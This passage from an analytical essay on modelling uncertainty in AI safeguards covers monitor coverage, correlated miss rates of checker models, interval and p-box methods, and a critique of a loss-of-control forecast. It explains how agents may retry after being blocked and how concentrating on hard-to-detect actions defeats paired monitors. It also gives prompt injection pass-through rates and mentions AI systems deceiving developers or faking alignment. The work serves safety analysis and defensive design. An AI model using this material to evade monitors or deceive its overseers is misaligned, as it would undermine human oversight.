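which means that c must exceed about 0.909. Someone who can't say whether coverage is 0.93 or 0.98 may still be confident that it is above 0.909, and that is enough to choose the two-check design. A point estimate can't settle the matter in this way, because 0.95 could mean "between 0.94 and 0.96" or "somewhere between 0.7 and 1", and only the first would justify the choice.

Knowing the break-even value also reduces the amount of evidence needed. Estimating a coverage of 0.95 to within one percentage point would take a sample of about 1,800 real harmful actions. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the same coverage exceeds the break-even value of 0.909 would take about 300, with roughly a four-in-five chance of success. At one harmful action per 1,000 tasks, the first sample would require about 1.8 million tasks and the second about 300,000.

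In this example, the designer's range for coverage starts at 0.90, slightly below the break-even value, so the choice is not quite certain. But the two-check design is only 0.009 worse at a coverage of 0.90, and it is 0.079 better at 0.99. The designer might still want a larger margin, because a second check also blocks more harmless actions. If the two-check design has to beat the other by at least 20 percent, the break-even coverage rises to 0.931.

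The break-even coverage also depends on the two miss probabilities, if check 1 is the same in both designs:

| | m2 = 0.1 | m2 = 0.2 | m2 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 = 0.05 | 0.945 | 0.950 | 0.965 |
| m1 = 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.938 |
| m1 = 0.3 | 0.714 | 0.737 | 0.815 |

If check 1 misses 30 percent of harmful actions, the two-check design is better at every coverage the designer considers plausible. If check 1 misses only 5 percent, check 2 has little left to catch, and the two-check design is better only if coverage is about 0.95 or more. By contrast, at the best guesses for c and m1, the two-check design is better for any m2 below 0.62, which includes the whole plausible range. So m2 is unlikely to affect the choice, although it accounts for a quarter of the variance in the risk ratio.

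### Four factors in a model of cyberattacks

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a sensitivity analysis of their nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model is a Bayesian network that multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each step of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Each step's probability depends on the success of the previous step and on how well an AI system does on tests of hacking skill.

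Nine human experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering as five imaginary experts, estimated them for the other eight. Claude also estimated the ransomware scenario, where its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. These gaps grow when the factors are multiplied together. If three factors are each 70 percent too low, their product is 97 percent too low. In some cases, the human estimates of the increase in total risk due to AI were more than ten times Claude's.

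To find out which factors caused the most uncertainty, Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta, which compares the distribution of total damage before and after fixing the value of one factor. The greater the distance between the two distributions, the more that factor contributes to the uncertainty. Unlike a Sobol index, delta doesn't rely on variance, which a few extreme outcomes can dominate. This is useful here because some of the distributions were very lopsided. In the human estimates for ransomware, for example, the average damage was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values.

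Fixing any one of the four factors left much of the uncertainty in the forecasts, and Murray and colleagues conclude that all four contribute about equally. Better data on a single factor, such as the number of attackers, would therefore not make the forecasts much more certain.

In a separate analysis, Murray and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed to the increase in damage when attackers use AI. Because the factors multiply, they gave each one credit in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio by which AI changed it. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their success rate, the first would get a third of the credit and the second two-thirds. The leading factor differed between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The two analyses can easily rank factors differently, since a factor may greatly increase the damage even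 when everyone agrees on its value.

The finding that all four factors contribute equally to the uncertainty is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the estimators' ranges. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. The language model's estimates varied less than the experts' did, and its ranges were less consistent in width. Human estimates for all nine scenarios might have shown that quantities contribute most.

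Narrow ranges can also affect the predicted damage. In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the models predicted that current AI would *reduce* the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to its ranges. The ranges for attacks without AI had long tails, which raised the average. The language model replaced them with narrower, more symmetric ranges, which lowered it.

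### Chosen ranges and missing parameters

The ranking for the two-check system also depends on the chosen ranges. If the designer narrows the range for coverage to between 0.93 and 0.97, its swing drops from 0.088 to 0.039, and m1 becomes the most important parameter in the one-at-a-time analysis. The new ranking is reasonable if the narrower range comes from good measurement, but a designer who is merely overconfident about coverage will get the same ranking. It is therefore worth repeating the analysis with wider ranges for any parameter that rests on opinion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests checking whether the order of importance stays the same when different people supply the estimates, though a stable order would show that the model is coherent but not that it is right.

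The standard methods also assume that the parameters vary independently, but higher coverage may come with a higher miss probability, as with safeguards in the kernel. Raising c from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the risk ratio from 0.069 to 0.030 if nothing else changes. If m1 also rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio stays at 0.069. Modelling such links is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

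Most importantly, a sensitivity analysis covers only the parameters in the model. The tables above don't show the effect of retries because the two-check formula has no retry probability. If the designer had included one and varied it from 0 to 0.8, its swing would have been 0.20, more than double that of coverage.

The cyberattack models have a similar gap. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, either by getting around its safeguards or by running a modified copy. Murray and colleagues note that the models could include the probability of obtaining this access, but they left it out because, they say, determined attackers can currently get most capabilities. They may well be right, but this probability would multiply all the other factors. If it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, it could change the predicted damage by a factor of ten, and an analysis of the original four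 factors would not detect any effect of safeguards.

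## What follows when only ranges are known?

Suppose the designer of the two-check system knows only that coverage is between 0.90 and 0.99, m1 is between 0.05 and 0.3, and m2 is between 0.1 and 0.5. Interval analysis computes the lowest and highest results that these ranges allow. A Monte Carlo simulation also needs a probability distribution from which to draw each parameter. Analysts who have only a range often use a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely, or a triangular one, in which values near a best guess are more likely.

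The risk ratio, R = 1 − c(1 − m1·m2), always falls as coverage (c) rises and rises with either miss probability (m1 or m2), so its lowest and highest values occur at the ends of the ranges.

| | c | m1 | m2 | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Worst case | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.235 |

The checks therefore reduce harmful actions by a factor of between 4 and 67 if their misses are independent. Without that assumption, the worst case is worse. If the designer gives each of the three parameters a uniform distribution and draws them independently, the fraction of harmful actions that remains is between about 0.045 and 0.17 in 90 percent of draws and above 0.2 in about 0.8 percent.

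### Information that nobody had

Nothing the designer knew supports the figure of 0.8 percent. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) describes a simpler version of the problem, which he put to a mailing list of risk analysts. He asked for the product of two numbers, given only that one lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied gave the interval from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic method, usually a Monte Carlo simulation with uniform inputs. The simulation has the same endpoints, but it makes products near the middle much more likely than products near the ends. Ferson objects that nothing in the question justifies this, since the true product could be 0.2 every time.

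The usual defence of assigning a uniform distribution to a range is that probabilities express an analyst's beliefs, and this distribution commits the analyst to the least. Ferson grants that this may be reasonable for a single unknown number, but rejects it for risk analysis because the result can be overconfident and an analyst's feelings should not decide how much danger the public faces.

The uniform distribution also depends on how the designer expresses the parameter. A uniform distribution for m1 gives a 50 percent chance that check 1 misses more than 17.5 percent of harmful actions. But the designer could instead describe the check by the number of harmful actions it examines per miss, which lies between 3.3 and 20. A uniform distribution over that range gives a 50 percent chance that the check misses more than 8.6 percent. Someone who knows only the range has no reason to prefer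 either distribution.

A distribution is easier to defend when the estimators have supplied more than a range. In the cyberattack study by Murray and colleagues, experts and language models gave a best guess and a level of confidence with each range. In almost every scenario, the resulting forecasts spread out as the assumed AI became more capable, which reflects the wider range of outcomes in the estimates.

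Treating ignorance as chance can make a danger seem to disappear. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) examines this problem in forecasts of satellite collisions. Suppose two satellites collide if they pass within 20 metres of each other, and the best estimate is a direct hit. If tracking errors are normally distributed in one dimension, a standard deviation of 10 metres gives a collision probability of 95 percent, while a standard deviation of 1,000 metres gives 1.6 percent. The calculated risk is lower with the worse data, although the satellites are no safer.

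*Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) argues that a single probability can't capture both chance and ignorance, and describes giving a lower and an upper probability instead. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which an evaluator could put a model's chance of producing inaccurate information between 25 and 50 percent rather than at 40 percent.

### Two designs with a check in common

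The alternative to the two-check design has only check 1, with a coverage of 0.99. Its risk ratio is 1 − 0.99(1 − m1), which lies between about 0.06 and 0.31. This range overlaps with that of the two-check design, so the designer needs to look at the difference D, the one-check ratio minus the two-check ratio. A positive D favours two checks.

Subtracting the intervals as if they were unrelated gives a range for D of about −0.18 to 0.29. But to reach −0.18, check 1 would have to miss 5 percent of harmful actions in one design and 30 percent in the other. It is the same check, so the calculation should use the same m1 for both:

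D = c(1 − m1·m2) − 0.99(1 − m1)

D rises with c and m1 and falls as m2 rises, so it ranges from −0.063 (at c = 0.90, m1 = 0.05 and m2 = 0.5) to 0.267 (at c = 0.99, m1 = 0.3 and m2 = 0.1). The wider range is still valid because it contains this one, but it also includes differences that no possible set of values could produce. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, warn that the tightest bounds are often hard to get when uncertain variables appear several times in a calculation.

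Even the correct range includes zero, so the designer can't be sure which design is better. The one-check design is better if its check is very good, the second check is poor, and the two-check design leaves many routes uncovered.

Using the same m1 for both designs assumes that check 1 has the same miss probability in each. The one-check design gets its higher coverage by sending actions to check 1 that used to bypass it, such as file edits, and check 1 may be worse at judging those. If so, m1 would differ somewhat between the designs, and the range for D would widen again.

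### Are intervals too wide to be useful?

Ferson and Tucker argue that a wide interval can still be enough for a decision, because the decision may need only one end of it. If the highest possible risk is below the acceptable limit, or the lowest is above it, nobody has to narrow the range any further. They report that results with clear implications are "surprisingly common", even when the inputs are very uncertain. For the two-check system, the reduction factor lies between 4 and 67, which is enough to show that the system meets a requirement for a threefold reduction, but not whether it meets one for a tenfold reduction. The main complaint about bare intervals is that they tell a designer little in cases like the tenfold one, and it is often fair.

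An interval can also help a designer choose between two designs when it doesn't show which has the lower risk. Wrongly choosing two checks would raise the risk ratio by at most 0.06, while wrongly choosing one check could raise it by 0.27. If the two designs cost the same and block equally many harmless actions, a designer who wants to limit the added risk from a wrong choice should therefore choose two checks.

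*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a different choice, between using the upper bound of a risk to be cautious and using the lower bound to avoid unnecessary regulation. Here two checks are better on either bound, because they have both the lower upper bound (0.235 against 0.31) and the lower lower bound (0.015 against 0.06). In other cases the two bounds will favour different designs, and the designer will have to decide how cautious to be.

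A designer who assumes uniform distributions over the ranges can calculate the probability that the two-check design is better, but the result depends on which quantities are assumed uniform. With all three parameters uniform, the probability is about 90 percent. If the number of actions per miss is uniform instead of m1, it drops to about 71 percent, even though the ranges are the same.

Using a range still means assuming that the parameter lies inside it. If m1 could be as high as 0.4, the worst case for the two-check design would rise from 0.235 to 0.28. A range estimated from test data can also miss the true value. If each of the three ranges is a 95 percent confidence interval, the probability that all three contain their true values is only guaranteed to be at least 85 percent.

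### Probability boxes

Analysts often know only part of a distribution, and a probability box, or p-box, lets them use that part without inventing the rest. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) defines a p-box by two curves. For every value x, the lower curve gives the smallest possible probability that the unknown quantity is at most x, and the upper curve gives the largest. The true cumulative distribution lies between them. The p-box reduces to an ordinary distribution if the curves coincide, and to an interval if the analyst knows only a minimum and a maximum.

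Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions in a month, and each independently gets past the safeguards with a probability equal to the risk ratio, which is somewhere between 0.015 and 0.235. The number that succeed depends on both chance and the unknown risk ratio. The probability that at most 20 succeed is between about 24 percent and nearly 100 percent, but the probability that at most 30 succeed is at least about 95 percent anywhere in that range. A company that could cope with 30 successful harmful actions a month could use this result without having to judge which risk ratios are likelier.

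Replacing the interval with a uniform distribution can badly understate such a probability. In another of Ferson's examples, an analyst multiplies a quantity with a known distribution by one known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.3. Monte Carlo simulation with a uniform distribution for the second quantity gives about a 15 percent chance that the product is below 1, but the p-box shows that the chance could be as high as 50 percent.

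P-boxes have two main drawbacks. They usually include some distributions that any expert would reject as far-fetched. The calculation also requires a model whose formulas the analyst can see. Ferson and Tucker note that if a simulator only returns results, analysts have to approximate the bounds by sampling, so they can't guarantee that the bounds contain the true distribution.

### Interval Markov chains

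Intervals can also replace the fixed probabilities in a Markov chain. The result is an interval Markov chain, in which each transition has a lowest and a highest probability. The probabilities of all the transitions out of a state must still add up to 1, so choosing a value for one limits the others (*Parametric Verification*, 2019). PRISM, a widely used program for analysing probabilistic models, accepts such intervals directly. If a user enters a move that succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, PRISM computes results that hold for every value in that range (*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, 2024).

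Retries, for example, add a loop to the two-check system. Suppose a blocked agent tries again with probability r, between 0 and 0.8, and each attempt succeeds with probability R, between 0.015 and 0.235. The chance of eventual harm is R / (1 − (1 − R)r). It ranges from 0.015, when R and r are both at their minimum, to 0.61, when both are at their maximum. Without retries, the maximum would be 0.235.

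*Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (2018) describes two ways to read the intervals. In the first, each transition has a fixed but unknown probability. In the second, the probabilities can take new values from the intervals each time the chain reaches a state. The second suits an AI agent better, because an agent may change its tactics after being blocked. Both readings give the same bounds in the retry example, so the 0.61 bound holds even if the agent gets better at evading the checks with each attempt, as long as its chance of success never exceeds 0.235. An ordinary Markov chain can't provide this guarantee, because its probabilities are the same on every attempt.

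The range for retries starts at zero, so the loop may not exist. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that intervals that start at zero make it harder to check complicated requirements about sequences of events. It provides different algorithms for these cases and derives probabilistic guarantees for models whose intervals come from sampled data.

### Choosing the next test

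When the interval is too wide for a decision, the designer has to decide what to measure next. Ferson and Tucker suggest "pinching" one parameter at a time, which means pretending to know its exact value and seeing how much the result narrows. The effect depends on what that value turns out to be:

| Parameter pinched | Reduction in the width of the risk-ratio interval |
|---|---|
| Coverage, c | 35 to 41% |
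| Miss probability of check 1, m1 | 11 to 51% |
| Miss probability of check 2, m2 | 9 to 49% |

Learning the coverage would narrow the interval by more than a third, whatever its value. Learning m1 or m2 would narrow it a lot if the check turned out to be good, but very little if it turned out to be bad.

Measuring m2 alone would not settle the choice between the two designs. Even if m2 were 0.1, D could still be anywhere from −0.045 to 0.267. Evidence that coverage exceeds about 0.965, or that m1 exceeds about 0.167, would decide it in favour of two checks, because these are the break-even values when the other parameters are at their least favourable.

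VERACITY, the tool by Alasmari and colleagues that chooses which components to test by sensitivity and cost, also considers how close each requirement is to being settled. It gives more weight to requirements whose confidence intervals are wide and have the required limit near the middle. If one requirement looks likely to fail, VERACITY concentrates on it, because a single failure ends the process.

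For the remote-care service, VERACITY confirmed three requirements at a testing cost of 55,000 units, compared with 125,000 for dividing the budget equally. Across 33 randomly generated versions of the problem, VERACITY had the lower testing cost in about 70 percent of cases at 90 percent confidence and in about 85 percent at 99 percent confidence. All the test results were simulated. Alasmari and colleagues point out that no strategy can guarantee the lowest cost, because the best division of tests depends on the values the tests are meant to find.

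VERACITY requires components that engineers can test separately. The two checks meet this condition, but coverage doesn't. Coverage is therefore the hardest parameter to test on demand, even though measuring it would most reliably narrow the interval.

### A narrow forecast of losing control

A preprint posted in June 2026 put the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent range of only 11.3 to 14.4 percent. The calculation uses a bow-tie diagram, which has a fault tree of causes on the left, the unwanted event in the middle and an event tree of consequences on the right. The causes are six threats, such as an AI seeking power or deceiving its developers about its goals. Each threat has a probability and two or three barriers that may fail, such as monitoring or an off switch. The model multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the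 six results.

All 23 inputs on the left side have triangular distributions, and the headline figures come from 1,000 Monte Carlo runs. The ranges are much wider than the result. Every barrier's failure probability spans 0.2, for example from 0.35 to 0.55, and the highest value for each threat is two to three times the lowest. Because the preprint lists these ranges, anyone can put them through other calculations:

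| Treatment of the same input ranges | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| Triangular distributions, drawn independently (as published) | 11.3 to 14.4% |
| Triangular distributions, all inputs high or low together | 6.4 to 23.5% |
| Bare intervals | 4.3 to 30.1% |

The first two rows are 90 percent ranges, and the third gives the lowest and highest possible results. Most of the published precision comes from drawing the inputs independently. In a typical run some inputs are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel, and running the simulation a million times would not widen the range. Splitting the six threats into twelve, each half as likely and with its own independently drawn inputs, would narrow the range further without adding any information about AI.

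The errors in the inputs are unlikely to be independent, because many of the inputs came from the same few reports and surveys. According to the preprint's notes, the source often contains no direct figure for the range. An analyst who reads those sources too optimistically will probably set many inputs too low at once.

Some barriers appear under several threats. "Scalable alignment techniques", for example, protect against three, and the simulation apparently draws a separate failure probability for each. Because the model adds up the threats, these separate draws make the total look too certain, whereas in the comparison of the two coding-agent designs, treating a shared parameter as separate made the difference look too uncertain. Drawing each shared barrier's failure probability only once would widen the range by about a fifth.

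The preprint's own sensitivity analysis supports the same conclusion. Moving the six threat probabilities together from their lowest to their highest values, with the barriers unchanged, raised the result from about 8.2 to 17.9 percent, a span three times the width of the published 90 percent range. The preprint attributes the narrow published range to "model consistency" and warns that correlated failures could raise the risk, but it also presents this narrowness as a sign of robustness under its assumptions. It cites a survey in which experts' estimates for a similar outcome ranged from 10 to 80 percent.

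The range of 11.3 to 14.4 percent therefore mainly reflects the modelling choices. The interval of 4.3 to 30.1 percent is a fairer summary of the inputs, but it still depends on the six threats being the right ones, each range containing the true value, and the barriers against each threat failing independently.

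## What happens to the estimate when safeguards fail together?

The risk ratio of 0.069 for the two-check system comes from multiplying the miss probabilities, 0.1 and 0.2, which assumes that check 2 is no more likely to miss an action when check 1 has missed it. Two checkers built on similar language models probably violate this assumption, because they are likely to mistake the same harmful commands for harmless ones. Engineers call these shared misses dependent failures.

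### The range that separate miss rates allow

Let j be the joint miss probability, the chance that both checks miss the same action. Knowing m1 and m2 doesn't determine j, but it does limit it. The two checks together can't miss more actions than the better one misses alone, so j can't exceed the smaller of m1 and m2. If m1 and m2 add up to more than 1, some of the misses have to overlap. These limits are the Fréchet bounds:

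max(0, m1 + m2 − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(m1, m2)

In the running example, j lies between 0 and 0.1, so the risk ratio, 1 − c(1 − j), lies between 0.05 and 0.145. Measuring c, m1 and m2 perfectly would not narrow this range. At the upper end of the range, check 2 catches nothing that check 1 misses. The rival design, with one check and a coverage of 0.99, has a risk ratio of 0.109. The two-check design has a lower risk ratio only if j is below about 0.062, roughly three times the product of m1 and m2.

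In the interval analysis, where the designer knows only ranges for the three parameters, independent checks reduce harmful actions at least fourfold. Without independence, the bounds allow a risk ratio as high as 0.37, a 2.7-fold reduction, so the designer can no longer promise even a threefold reduction.

A correlation coefficient, ρ, fixes where j falls between the bounds. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation:

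j = m1·m2 + ρ√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

For the two checks this is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. The two-check design loses its advantage once ρ exceeds about 0.35.

### Why separately built checks miss the same things

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the results. The method rests on the hope that separate teams make separate mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the mistakes will coincide even if the teams have no influence on one another. The argument is short:

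1. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on x.
2. Pick two of these programs independently. The chance that both fail on x is θ(x)².
3. Average over all inputs. The chance that both fail on a random input is E[θ²], which equals (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two average failure probabilities, which is the estimate if the programs fail independently. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

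Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for a hypothetical but plausible distribution of difficulty across inputs, in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude if they failed independently, but it cuts the rate by about two orders of magnitude when difficulty varies in this way.

Two different safeguards need not find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, A and B. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

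P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Suppose 90 percent of an agent's harmful actions are easy to spot and 10 percent are hard, perhaps because the agent has put the damaging command inside a long script. Suppose also that, within each group, the two checks fail independently.

| Harmful actions | Share | Check 1 misses | Check 2 misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.0024 |
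| Hard | 10% | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.7544 |
| All | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0776 |

The average miss probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.2, so testing each check separately would show nothing unusual. But the joint miss probability is almost four times their product, and the risk ratio rises from 0.069 to 0.124. The one-check design now has the lower risk ratio, at 0.109. The joint miss probability is so high because 82 percent of the actions that check 1 misses are hard, and check 2 catches very few hard actions.

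The covariance can also be negative. If check 2 missed only 2 percent of the actions that are hard for check 1, and 22 percent of the rest, its average would still be 0.2, but j would fall to 0.0056 and the risk ratio to 0.055. A designer can aim for this by pairing checks that work differently. For example, a fixed rule against writing outside the project folder applies as strictly to a disguised command as to an obvious one. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in advance for a real system. They also warned that a more diverse second check can be so much less reliable that the pair ends up worse.

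### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption directly. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of an older, heavily tested program.

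The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. More than one programmer forgot one of the possible orders of the points when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

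Redundancy still reduced failures. Single programs failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and majority votes among three programs failed on about 40. Multiplying the programs' failure rates would have given an estimate of about one per million.

The result drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students. They argued that a class project with casual methods and too little testing was not real N-version programming, and that their own, more disciplined experiment had produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published a test of whether failures coincided. Its 64-page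 specification also prescribed much of the design, which left the programmers less room to differ.

The critics were right that small student programs are weak evidence of how large the effect is in industrial software, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem they tested. The better answer to the critics on independence is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of them, John Kelly. The group tested 20 programs written under a more controlled process and, according to Knight and Leveson, also rejected independence. The question matters in practice again because language models write code cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions of a program from one specification.

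### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Checkers from different companies may still fail on the same actions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This suggests that better checkers may also be less independent.

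The designer can't put these figures directly into the two-check formula, because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If checks can only allow or block, two checks that miss a harmful action always give the same wrong answer. The designer needs to know how often both checks miss the same harmful action.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same true and false claims, and read the judgements both from the models' text answers and from probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of truth or falsehood in a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the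 same, at 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families. For individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, largely because some models were much more accurate than others.

If the two checks had these correlations, the risk ratio would be 0.099 for checkers from different families and 0.110 for checkers from the same family, which is slightly above the one-check design's 0.109. Two checks would therefore do better than one only if the checkers came from different families. The second checker's accuracy matters as much. If it came from another family but missed 30 percent of harmful actions instead of 20, the ratio would rise to 0.112. These correlations are only a rough guide, because they come from judging factual claims, which is a different task from judging shell commands.

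Shared errors especially harm majority votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but correct models were sometimes outvoted. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this, because on inputs where most programs fail, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely. A system that blocks an action whenever any check flags it avoids this problem, but it also blocks an action whenever any check raises a false alarm.

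### The beta factor

Engineers who assess power plants and industrial safety systems rarely try to model difficulty. A common shortcut is the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables its twin as well, such as a flood or a maintenance error. If each of two identical components fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is about 0.0001, a hundred times the product. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so making the components better at resisting separate faults would barely help. Adding the twin can't reduce failures by much more than a factor of 1/β, however reliable the components are.

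The formula needs a small change because the two checks have different miss probabilities. Suppose that check 2 is certain to miss a share β of the actions that check 1 misses, and misses 20 percent of the rest. Then j = βm1 + (1 − β)m1·m2. For hardware, β is usually 0.1 or less, and β = 0.1 gives a risk ratio of 0.077, which is clearly better than the one-check design. But the case with easy and hard actions corresponds to a β of 0.72, so a designer who used the hardware value would choose the wrong design.

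Hardware engineers can estimate β from decades of records of pumps and valves that failed together. Nobody has such records for AI checkers, and even good records might not stay valid. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could represent something that varies from input to input, and their objection is more serious when there are attackers. In the example, an attacker who learns to send only the hard kind of action gets past both checks 75 percent of the time and raises the risk ratio to 0.77, although neither check has changed.

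### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

An analyst without failure rates can still ask which conditions would defeat several safeguards at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) does this for seven techniques meant to stop advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. It starts from defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protections so that one can fail without causing harm. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 0.1 if their failures always coincide.

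They compared the techniques against seven failure modes, including sudden jumps in AI capability, models that only pretend to share human goals during training, and tasks whose results are as hard to judge as to produce. Three techniques turned out to share almost all of them:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer;
- a variant in which another AI gives the feedback;
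- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

All three safeguards adjust a pretrained model using someone's judgement of its outputs, so an error in that judgement, or a model that games it, can defeat all of them. Using them together therefore adds much less protection than three independent safeguards would.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining AI debate with representation engineering. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. They argue that each technique makes up for most of the other's weaknesses, but both fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. Of the seven techniques, only the proposed "Scientist AI" avoids that problem.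 It would explain and predict without pursuing goals, but would probably be less capable than ordinary models.

Dung and Mai stress that their analysis rests on judgement, and some entries in their table are debatable. They mark iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Identifying a shared failure mode helps a modeller see where independence is implausible, and so where to draw an arrow between two safeguards in a Bayesian network, but it doesn't show how often the condition behind the failure will occur.

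### A calculation for layered defences

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) apply the product rule to an insurance company's AI assistant, using invented detection rates, in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In a direct prompt injection, a user types instructions meant to override the assistant's own. The model refuses 60 percent of these, an input filter catches 70 percent and an output filter catches 50 percent. If the three layers fail independently, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6 percent, get through. Without that assumption, the Fréchet bounds put the share between 0 and 30 percent.

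The calculation holds up better for attacks that one strong layer handles. An indirect injection hides its instructions in a document that the assistant retrieves, where the input filter hardly ever catches it. With the model and both filters, 42 percent still succeed. Darapaneni and colleagues then add a quarantine, in which a separate model without any permissions reads the documents and passes on only a summary. It stops 90 percent, so the product falls to 4.2 percent. Even if all the layers failed together as often as possible, no more than 10 percent could get through, because the quarantine alone stops the rest. Document permissions are the only layer that works against requests for files the user has no right to see, so the 2 percent that still get through don't depend on whether the layers fail independently.

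Darapaneni and colleagues checked their formula with a Monte Carlo simulation, which agreed to within 1.5 percentage points. But the simulation uses the formula's rates and treats the layers as independent, so it confirms only the arithmetic. The researchers name several ways the independence assumption fails in practice. For example, the same inputs fool filters built on the same family of models, and if the input filter can't read Telugu written in Latin script, the output filter probably can't either.

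### Testing the safeguards on the same cases

Testing two checks separately, even with large samples, can't narrow the joint miss rate j beyond the Fréchet bounds. Running both checks on the *same* harmful actions measures j directly. With 400 planted actions in the running example, the expected number of joint misses is about 8 if the checks are independent and about 31 under the mixture of easy and hard actions, a difference that chance would almost never produce. If the budget is tight, the designer can run check 2 on only the actions that check 1 missed, since j equals m1 times check 2's miss rate on those actions. The test of Scheerer's two steering networks similarly avoided the problem by measuring their combined output.

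Anthropic's experiment with planted commands happened to have this design, since human testers and the automatic checker judged the same commands. If the testers' errors had been independent of the checker's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they blocked 6. Requiring human approval as well would therefore have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. A reviewer who saw just the commands the checker had passed might do better, but the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

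The test cases have to include hard actions in realistic proportion. A test set with only the easy actions in the example would give a joint miss rate of 0.0024, the product of 0.02 and 0.12, and the designer would conclude that the checks were independent. Dependence comes from the mix of cases as well as from the checks, so a test set that is too uniform will hide it.

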